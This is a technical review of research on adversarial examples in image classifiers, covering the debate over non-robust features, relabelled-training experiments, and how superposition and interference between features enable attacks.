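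The fixed-target result doesn't have this problem. In the cat-and-dog example, fixed targets leave cats at 0.9 with the label "dog" and dogs at −0.9 with the label "cat", so a classifier that uses the feature still learns the wrong rule. Goh's linear classifier, trained on the fixed-target set, scored 6.81% on clean images, below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

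Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, applied the random-target test to five sets of medical images with a max-norm budget of 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the individual classes so that common classes don't dominate. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 59.24% on a set of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia set, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from leakage, since the study didn't include a fixed-target set.

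The same experiments suggest that non-robust features can predict the label across a whole dataset and still fail when the images change slightly. On clean tissue images, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. When Mouton and colleagues degraded the test images with noise, blur and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. They attribute the ordinary network's larger drop to its reliance on non-robust features.

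### Could the labels be passing on what the first network knew?

In another contribution to the Distill discussion, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace (2019) proposed a different reading, supported by an experiment on unperturbed images. Wallace trained a CIFAR-10 network for only two epochs (passes through the data), so that it still made many mistakes. Wallace then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training images that the first network had misclassified, labelled with its wrong predictions. Although every label was wrong, the new network classified 49.7% of clean test images correctly.

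Wallace regards both this and training on relabelled images as forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The second network can learn something about how the first classifies images even from its wrong answers. In another of Wallace's experiments, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained on those labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

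Engstrom and colleagues replied that a kind of distillation does take place, but argued that it supports their account. For example, a half-trained network may have associated green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labeled a horse in a field a frog. A new network can learn the association from this mistake, and the association helps on clean images only because frogs tend to appear against green. If the first network's errors came from patterns with no predictive value, the new network would learn nothing useful from them.

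Wallace's experiment shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but it does not explain the fixed-target result. Wallace's images already contained something that made the first network misclassify them. In the fixed-target set, the first network originally classified most cats correctly, so the attacker had to add whatever made it classify them as deer. The information about deer must therefore be in the perturbation. But that information comes through the first network, so the fixed-target experiment cannot show whether the network represents it in a natural form or in one peculiar to its own internal organisation.

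### Removing non-robust features from the data

If networks are vulnerable because the data contain non-robust features, removing these features should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can pick them out of a photograph by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The features it uses to classify are the activations in its last layer before the class scores, and these should be mostly robust.

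For each training image $x$, they started from another training image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the network's activations in that layer, and $x_r$ is the new image, which keeps the label of $x$. The starting image is unrelated to this label, so any feature left over from it should be useless for predicting the label. This assumes that the adjustment doesn't also introduce predictive features that the robust network doesn't use.

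The resulting images form the robustified set. As a control, the researchers built a second set in the same way but matched the activations of an ordinarily trained network, whose features need not be robust. They then trained new networks on both sets without any defence and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
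|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Robustified set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control set shows that the procedure itself does not make networks robust. Engstrom and colleagues also take the result to mean that no standard part of training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, fully explains vulnerability, because the same parts produced a more robust network once the data had changed.

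Some of this robustness may not be real. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) trained four other networks on the published robustified set and attacked them with an L2 budget of 0.5. A small convolutional network kept 63.73% accuracy under PGD but 0.47% under AutoAttack, and none of the four kept more than 7% under AutoAttack. The networks were so confident about the images they classified correctly that the loss around these images was almost flat. This left PGD without a useful gradient, even though adversarial examples were close by.

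Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering the training images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the AutoAttack test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and measured 8.24% accuracy without augmentation and 19.49% with random flips and crops. The second figure is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues originally obtained, also with augmentation. Some of the robustness is therefore real, but at this budget it is less than a third of what adversarial training achieves.

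Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to differences between the robustified images and real ones. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on new images made the same way, and 48.27% on the original test images. An imperfect filter could also explain part of the gap, as could vulnerabilities that come from the network and so remain however the data are changed. The robustified set shows that the data matter, but it supports the account much less strongly than the fixed-target set does.

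### The two-Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. The two classes are Gaussian clouds of points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same shape, given by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A classifier that has learned the correct $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ assigns a point $x$ to a class by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$. No other classifier makes fewer errors, so any vulnerability it has cannot come from overfitting.

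The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ defines the Mahalanobis distance, under which a step counts as longer in directions where the data vary less. An attacker's L2 budget measures every direction in the same way. Where the data vary little, a step that is short for the attacker can therefore be long for the classifier, and this mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable.

In an example with two coordinates, the first has class means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has class means of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second separates the classes better because its means lie two standard deviations from zero rather than one. The best classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time on clean points. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.25 reduces the classifier's accuracy to 1.3%. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has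 84.1% accuracy on clean points and 77.3% under the same attack.

The best classifier's weight vector is at an angle of 83 degrees to the line between the class means. Tanay and Griffin would call this boundary strongly tilted, but here the tilt comes from real information about the classes.

The paper's first theorem concerns an attacker who may make perturbations of any size but pays a price $C$ for size. The attack then raises the model's loss by

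$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C s_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $s_i$ is the variance of the data in direction $i$. If $C s_i$ is 10, that direction adds about 0.23 to the loss, but if it is 1.1, the direction adds 120. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, because the two ways of measuring distance then agree. The loss here measures how well the model fits the points, and is not the same as its error rate.

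According to the second theorem, robust training still finds the correct class means but learns a different covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the attacker's measure of distance, and λ gets smaller as the budget grows, at least for small budgets. Robust training mixes the attacker's measure of distance into the data's measure. In the example above, setting λ to 10 makes the two weights almost equal, which lowers clean accuracy to 86% and raises accuracy under attack to 77%.

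A third theorem states that robust training can bring the classifier's gradient closer to the line between the class means. This could explain why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people, although photographs are much more complicated than two Gaussian clouds. The paper also gives an example in which robustness does not require giving up accuracy. A perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile.

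### What the account leaves open

Ilyas and colleagues state that their findings leave room for adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. They cite Nakkiran (2019), whose *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* gives a method for making adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. In a later reply, Engstrom and colleagues add that overfitting and high dimension can also produce adversarial examples.

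They also deny that the dataset is the only cause of adversarial examples. The images may contain a useful non-robust feature that some networks don't learn, and some features may be learnable only by certain architectures. They claim that fixing a network's faults will not be enough to make it robust, because it could still improve its accuracy by relying on fragile patterns that predict the label.

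## Do all adversarial examples use predictive features?

The fixed-target experiment shows that a new network can learn features from PGD perturbations that help it classify clean images. It does not show that every adversarial example contains such features. Nakkiran found attacks that fool one network almost every time, yet a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

### Attacks that teach nothing

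PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and may add real features of that class even if the attack could succeed without them. In Nakkiran's example, an attack changes a picture of a dog so that the model classifies it as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue backgrounds, so following the gradient may make the picture bluer.

To avoid such features, Nakkiran trained the network to be attacked, $f$, and ten more networks of the same design, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack follows the direction

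$$-\left(\nabla_x L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i, x, y)\right)$$

where $y$ is the true class. The first term moves the image towards the target class according to $f$, while the second keeps it in its true class according to the other ten. If a bluer picture looks more like a plane to all eleven networks, the two terms pull in opposite directions. The attack therefore has to use something that affects $f$ but not the others.

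Nakkiran tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 2.5, which is five times the L2 budget that Ilyas and colleagues used. The last two columns show what a new network did with clean images after training on a fixed-target set made with each attack:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Relabelled training: correct class | Relabelled training: next class |
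|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's attacks learned the visible pattern and gave most clean images the label of the next class. The attack method succeeded on nearly every image, so such attacks aren't rare accidents.

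The low accuracy in relabelled training makes the case that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features look slightly stronger than it is. The second term may add features of the true class as well as suppress those of the target class. The added features carry the wrong label in the new training set, which would lower accuracy further. Even so, features that all eleven networks share cannot easily explain why only one of them fails.

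Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result, since they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw it as further evidence that attacks transfer because they contain predictive features. They had already plotted how well networks learned from the fixed-target set against how easily attacks transferred to them, and Nakkiran's attacks fell on the same trend line.

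Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image was all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule withstands any max-norm perturbation up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable as it fitted the wrong labels. This is much like Tanay and Griffin's example with noise images, but in a deep network.

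Some adversarial examples don't require training data. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step is enough to change the output of most two-layer networks with random weights, except perhaps extremely wide ones. An untrained network isn't accurate to begin with, but its sensitivity cannot come from learned patterns.

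Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can define a second feature that has the same value on every real image but can be changed by a small perturbation. This second feature meets the definition of useful and non-robust even if the images contain no fragile pattern. Goh proposed a similar construction, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiment is stricter than their definition. An attack on such a feature would change only the part that has no predictive value. In the fixed-target set, the predictive part would still be paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on that set would fail on clean images.

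### Why relabelled training can work

Both sides of this exchange treat relabelled training as a test for predictive features. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out mathematically why it can succeed in a simple case. There are two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer trains indefinitely on images that are nearly orthogonal to one another as vectors. By an earlier theorem, the network then classifies an input $z$ by the sign of

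$$F(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n\,(x_n \cdot z)$$

where $x_n$ are the training images, $y_n$ their labels and $\lambda_n$ positive weights. The network in effect compares the input with every training image, adding the similarities to one class and subtracting the similarities to the other.

The best L2 attack on this rule always moves the image along the same line, in the direction $v = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, a weighted sum of all the training images with one class added and the other subtracted. An attack with target 1 adds a multiple of $v$, and an attack with target −1 subtracts the same multiple. Multiplying each perturbation by its new label gives the same result in both cases, so the perturbations reinforce one another during relabelled training. The visible images have random labels, so their contributions largely cancel.

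The new network's rule has one term for each of these effects:

$$F_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\,(x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\|v\|}$$

Here $t_n$ are the target labels and $\lambda'_n$ the new network's weights. The first term comes from the mislabelled images. The second comes from the perturbations and always agrees with the original network. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the ratio of the second term to the first grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many training images make the ratio ten times larger. The theorem excludes test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

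The proof requires nearly orthogonal inputs, which photographs are not, and an unrealistically small budget. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes both restrictions and instead assumes that the hidden layer is so wide that its weights barely change during training. A perturbation is then a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder, which matters less as the number of coordinates and the training time grow. With high probability, the new network agrees with the first on a given input if the main part of each network's rule gives a clear enough answer and the two answers match. More coordinates always make it easier for both answers to be clear enough, while more images or a larger budget help only up to a point.

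Kumano and colleagues regard both papers as support for the non-robust-feature account, but the theorems show only that the second network copies the first. The difference is clear in one of their own experiments, where they trained a network on random noise with random labels, so it had no pattern to discover and could only memorise the labels. They then perturbed fresh noise images to attack this network and trained a second network on the results. With 10,000 coordinates and 10,000 perturbed images, the second network gave 99% of the original noise images their assigned labels. A network trained on noise without the perturbations got 50%, the same as guessing.

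Perturbations can therefore pass on whatever a network has learned, including arbitrary labels. If the first network classifies new photographs well, so will a copy of it. Successful training on relabelled examples is therefore weaker evidence that the attack used a special class of fragile patterns. The blend of training images in $v$ may contain both robust and non-robust features, and Kumano and colleagues say they do not consider which kind the perturbations contain.

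The theory explains the fixed-target result much less well. The theorems in the main text of both papers assume random target labels. If each class is always given the same wrong label, the visible content of the images no longer cancels out and instead consistently pushes the new network towards the wrong rule. To analyse the two-class version of this case, the first paper also assumes that ordinary networks focus on non-robust features. Random-target success can therefore be explained without non-robust features, but fixed-target success is still fairly good evidence for them.

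That stricter test does not succeed everywhere. Kumano and colleagues ran it on three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They also tried sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels. Guessing would give 10% in each case:

| Fixed-target training, clean test accuracy | L2 attack | Max-norm attack | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
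| Fashion-MNIST | 25.1% | 22.9% | 1.31% |
| MNIST | 38.4% | 10.3% | 0.71% |

The evidence that perturbations contain predictive features is strongest for photographs and weak for sparse attacks. A low score doesn't rule out useful features in a perturbation, because the shape of a digit or a shoe may be so easy to learn that the network ignores everything else.

### Useful under which training method?

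A feature counts as useful for Ilyas and colleagues if it correlates with the label. Li and colleagues consider this too lenient. If someone stamps a small mark on every training picture of a cat, the mark predicts the label perfectly but has nothing to do with cats. They proposed that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods, and compared ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from images alone:

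- Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

For both CIFAR-10 and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues built one training set meant to contain only robust features and another meant to contain only non-robust ones. They used the same activation-matching procedure as for the robustified set. They then trained a network on each set with each method, fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations, and tested the classifier on clean images. They divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images, so a score of 1 means the two accuracies were equal.

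On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Under supervised training alone, the two scored almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823, according to figures from Ilyas and colleagues. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust features scored 0.880 with supervised training and 0.861 with diffusion training, while non-robust features scored 0.645 and 0.141.

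Non-robust features from the other methods were equally specialised. Those from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning but 18.71% with supervised training. Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, not "real" features.

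This conclusion depends on their stricter meaning of "useful". A pattern can correlate with the label but give little help in filling in a hidden patch. The experiment also favours robust features. In the non-robust set, the visible content of each picture is unrelated to its label, and a network that learns without labels is likely to rely on visible content. Contrastive learning also alters its training images heavily, which could wipe out faint patterns. Even so, non-robust features kept some value, since they scored better than guessing, which would get only a little above 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

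The original claim that these features predict labels therefore still holds, but the results are evidence against treating the features as a fixed property of the images that any good model will learn. The fragile patterns a network uses seem to depend heavily on its training objective.

### How many attacks use non-robust features?

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of attack exist, but not how often an ordinary attack produces each. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure this. They define adversarial bugs as adversarial examples that do not work by adding or removing non-robust features, and describe them as blind spots of one set of weights.

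Their measure relies on the assumption that networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, learn much the same features. For each attacked network they trained four more and averaged their outputs. They then compared this average, $\tilde f$, on the original image $x$ and the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\rho}$$

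The Jensen–Shannon distance $JS$ is zero if the two sets of class probabilities are identical, and grows as they diverge. Dividing by $\rho$, the average distance between clean images of the original class and the target class, puts the result on a common scale. A value near 1 means the attack changed the other networks' outputs about as much as substituting a real image of the target class would. Crawford and colleagues take a value near 0, where the outputs barely change, as the sign of a bug.

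They checked the measure against attacks built by Nakkiran's method to be non-transferable. Fixed-target training on these attacks gave 7.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 33.4% for ordinary PGD attacks. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, 95.1% of the PGD attacks still produced the target label. Of the non-transferable attacks, only 3.9% still did, and 85.7% returned to the original class.

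Crawford and colleagues then applied the measure to 100-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. The table shows the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10, the loosest of their three thresholds for a bug. A dash means they give no figure for that budget.

| Max-norm budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, ordinary training | SVHN, adversarial training |
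|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

Bugs are common among the weakest attacks and become rare as the perturbation budget grows. Their exact share depends on the threshold used to define them. With a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the share of bugs for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 1/255 falls from 64.3% to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between bugs and adversarial examples that use predictive features. The percentages also exclude failed attacks, and at 1/255 that network still classified 66.5% of images correctly.

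At 8/255, PGD produced almost no bugs against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, yet Nakkiran's method found non-transferable attacks for 98.6% of images at the same budget. The results are compatible because Nakkiran's method deliberately searches for non-transferable attacks, while PGD does not. PGD usually keeps lowering its loss after the label has changed, so it may move past a nearby bug and alter features that the networks share.

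Experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation give some evidence that the two kinds are distinct. This training method looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it did not make the shared features harder to alter. The smallest effective perturbation that followed the other networks' gradients averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) with or without it. Adversarial training raised this average to 0.051 (about 13/255).

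Training on the robustified set gives little protection, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on such a set kept only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, but that just 9.6% of the successful attacks were bugs by the same measure, with a threshold of 0.10. They concluded that non-robust features had reappeared, probably because robust features are partly built from fragile ones. In their view, a network's features depend partly on how it processes its input, so changing the images cannot reliably remove the fragile ones.

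A high value of the measure shows that several networks share a weakness, but not that the weakness predicts the label. Networks of the same design could also share a weakness caused by their architecture or training. The share of attacks above the threshold is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share that non-robust features can explain. For PGD at 8/255, this limit is nearly 100% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 90% for both SVHN networks and 63% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. At 1/255, it is about 36% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

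The claim that adversarial examples use predictive features best fits standard gradient attacks on ordinary supervised image classifiers, when the attack can change each pixel by several brightness steps. It does not cover attacks designed not to transfer between models, or vulnerability caused by fitting wrong labels. Crawford and colleagues link bugs, the adversarial examples that don't use predictive features, to sharp bends in the loss. They do not establish what causes the bends, but interference between features in superposition is one candidate.

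## How does interference between superposed features create adversarial examples?

Interference could explain why an attack works on one network but not on similar ones, because interference depends on how each network arranges its features. In very small networks, researchers can read this arrangement directly from the weights. They can then calculate which attack should work best, and test whether a network whose features don't overlap still has adversarial examples.

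### Why interference is small until someone attacks

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activation vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$. If every direction has length 1, Stevinson and colleagues write the reading for feature $j$ as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is the interference. Each other feature adds its activation multiplied by the inner product of its direction with $v_j$. This inner product can be positive or negative and is zero only if the two directions are orthogonal.

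The sum usually stays small because real data are sparse: most features are inactive on any one input. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the inner product between two of them is typically about 0.2 in size. Suppose feature $j$ has a positive inner product with 50 of the other features and a negative one with the rest. If an ordinary input activates two other features at a strength of 0.5, the interference on $j$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The network can remove it with a bias of −0.2 followed by a ReLU.

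An attacker can ignore sparsity and change many features at once. Raising the 50 features with positive inner products by 0.05 each adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.5 to the reading of feature $j$. The bias subtracts 0.2, which leaves 0.3, so the network responds as if feature $j$ were present, although the attacker never changed it. Raising only feature $j$ by 0.05 would have had no effect, because the bias would have removed the increase.

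Gorton and Lewis compare this with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its guarantees hold with high probability for random signals, but not for signals an adversary has chosen. They also suggest that the damage builds up in a deep network, because each layer passes its false readings to the next, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

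### The best attack on a pair of classes

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack for a simple classification task. Each of $k$ classes has one or more inputs between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and the true class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. The network has to make this comparison after squeezing the inputs through $m$ dimensions:

$$h = W_e x, \qquad z = W_d h$$

The encoder $W_e$ gives each input a direction $v_i$ in the narrow layer. The decoder $W_d$ has one row $w_c$ for each class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score $z_c$. After training, the encoder and decoder directions for each class are nearly the same.

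This task has two advantages over photographs. The inputs are the features, so researchers don't have to guess which features the network represents. The true class also follows from a rule, so they can recalculate it after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's predicted class but not the true class.

To turn class $s$ into class $t$, the attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, $z_t - z_s = (w_t - w_s) \cdot h$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $h$ by $W_e \delta$, and so changes the difference by

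$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e \delta = \delta \cdot W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

For a fixed L2 length, an inner product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s), \qquad \text{or for each input,} \qquad \delta_i \propto v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

If all the class directions are orthogonal and of equal length, this attack raises the inputs of class $t$, lowers those of class $s$ and changes no others. It succeeds only if the total for $t$ becomes larger than the total for $s$, and then the true class has changed too. If the directions overlap, the attack also changes the inputs of other classes. Those changes affect the scores of $s$ and $t$ without affecting which of the two has the larger total.

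### Four classes in two dimensions

In a small example, four classes have one input each and are represented along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0) belongs to class 1 because its first value is the largest. Its activation vector is (0.5, 0.4), which gives readouts of 0.5 for class 1, 0.4 for class 2, and negative numbers for the other two, so the network classifies it correctly.

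If the input changes to (0.46, 0.44, 0.04, 0), the largest value is still the first, so the true class is still 1. But the third value is subtracted from the first in the activation vector, which becomes (0.46 − 0.04, 0.44) = (0.42, 0.44). The readouts are 0.42 for class 1 and 0.44 for class 2, so the network misclassifies the input as class 2. No input value has changed by more than 0.04.

The formula gives the same attack. The difference $w_2 - w_1$ is (−1, 1), and its inner products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The attacker should therefore lower inputs 1 and 4 and raise inputs 2 and 3, all by the same amount. Input 4 stays at zero because it can't go lower.

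If the other three inputs each change by $s$, the true gap between classes 1 and 2 shrinks from 0.1 to $0.1 - 2s$. The gap between their readouts shrinks faster, to $0.1 - 3s$, because input 3 contributes too. The network's answer changes when $s$ passes 0.033, while the true class doesn't change until $s$ passes 0.05. Any $s$ between these values gives an adversarial example. Without interference from input 3, both gaps would close at the same $s$.

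### Superposition that does no harm

Overlap between directions doesn't always create this opportunity. Put three classes in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Every pair of directions has an inner product of −0.5, so the interference is strong. The readout for class $j$ is

$$a_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne j} a_i = \tfrac{3}{2}\,a_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\,T$$

where $T$ is the total of all three inputs. Interference subtracts the same amount, half of $T$, from every class, so the class with the largest input always has the highest readout. Three features share two dimensions, which is superposition by any definition, yet this network has no adversarial examples at all.

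A linear encoder and decoder can pick the largest input every time if the inner products between different feature directions are all equal. Up to $m + 1$ directions can be arranged this way in $m$ dimensions, like the four corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. With more than $m + 1$ classes, no linear encoder and decoder can pick the largest input every time, so some adversarial examples are unavoidable.

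The interference pattern, meaning the full table of inner products between feature directions, also determines which inputs an attacker should change. Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks that both represent class 1 along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). The first network places class 3 halfway between these directions. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 then doesn't change input 3, because any change to it would affect the scores for both classes equally. The second network places class 3 along (1, −1), scaled to length 1, so the attacker should lower input 3 more than any other. Both networks have three classes in two dimensions and weight matrices of the same rank, so neither the number of classes per dimension nor the rank could predict that the best attacks differ.

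Crowding still makes the network easier to attack on average. Suppose classes are evenly spaced around a circle and only one input is active, at a strength of 1. Changing the true class takes a perturbation of L2 length 0.71, however many classes there are. Changing the network's answer also takes 0.71 with three classes, but only 0.58 with four, 0.38 with six and 0.26 with eight. Each extra class moves the neighbouring directions closer together and gives the attacker another input to perturb.

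### Networks that reconstruct their input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, were the first to test the link between superposition and adversarial examples. Their networks squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to reconstruct the original list:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The matrix $W^\top W$ describes how features interfere with each other. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affects its own reconstruction. With superposition, the row is more like (1, $c$, $-c$, $c$, …) for some small number $c$, so an attacker can change the first feature's reconstruction by perturbing any feature with a nonzero entry. An attack's success is measured by how much it increases the reconstruction error, since these networks have no classes.

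The amount of superposition depends on how sparse the features are. When every feature is active on every input, the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest. As the features become sparser, interference does less damage on ordinary inputs, and the network represents more of them. Elhage and colleagues could therefore vary superposition by training networks on data of different sparsity. They limited the L2 length of attacks to 10% of the average input's.

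Ordinary gradient attacks worked badly on the sparsest data because the output ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, and a ReLU at zero passes back no gradient. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature from its row of $W^\top W$ and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

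They also argued that more data may not help, because even with unlimited sparse data, the network with the lowest error uses superposition and so remains vulnerable to adversarial examples. This distinguishes the mechanism from overfitting, which more data should reduce. But they were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there were already convincing explanations that didn't involve it.

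Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was active from 100% to 10% of the time. Using Elhage and colleagues' attack, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. That attack targets one output at a time, which may not be the best way to raise the total error. For their main results, they therefore added a little noise to the input, to get around the missing gradients, and took one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but this time with a marked dip.

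The dip came where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions and every pair at right angles to the others. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but a likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't add up small contributions from many features. The overlap is also negative, so activating one feature can suppress its partner but can't activate it. Antipodal pairs can still be attacked, as in the worked example, where the four classes form two such pairs.

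Changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the network, so superposition might not have caused the difference. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their hypothesis, because sparser inputs leave more ReLUs at zero, where small changes have no effect. Adversarial training gives a better check because it changes the network without changing the sparsity of the data. They trained a second group of networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than the ordinary ones and represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

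In a brief earlier experiment, Elhage and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced superposition. To remove it completely, they needed attacks with 80% of the input's length, which is far too large to count as a small perturbation. Superposition therefore seems hard to remove through adversarial training, presumably because representing fewer features raises the error on clean inputs.

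The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than we would predict from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some interference patterns are harder to exploit than others, as we would expect from the three classes at 120 degrees.

### Is features per dimension a good measure?

These results rely on a simple way of counting features. In the reconstruction networks, a feature that the network represents has a direction of length close to 1, and a feature that it ignores has a length close to 0. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives roughly the number of features represented. Dividing by the number of dimensions gives

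$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared weights. For the four classes above it is 2, and for the three at 120 degrees it is 1.5.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that this can't be a general measure of superposition, because it can change greatly while the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, if a ReLU network has no biases and picks the answer with the highest score, doubling the weights of one layer doubles all the scores. The network's answers don't change, but the measure quadruples.

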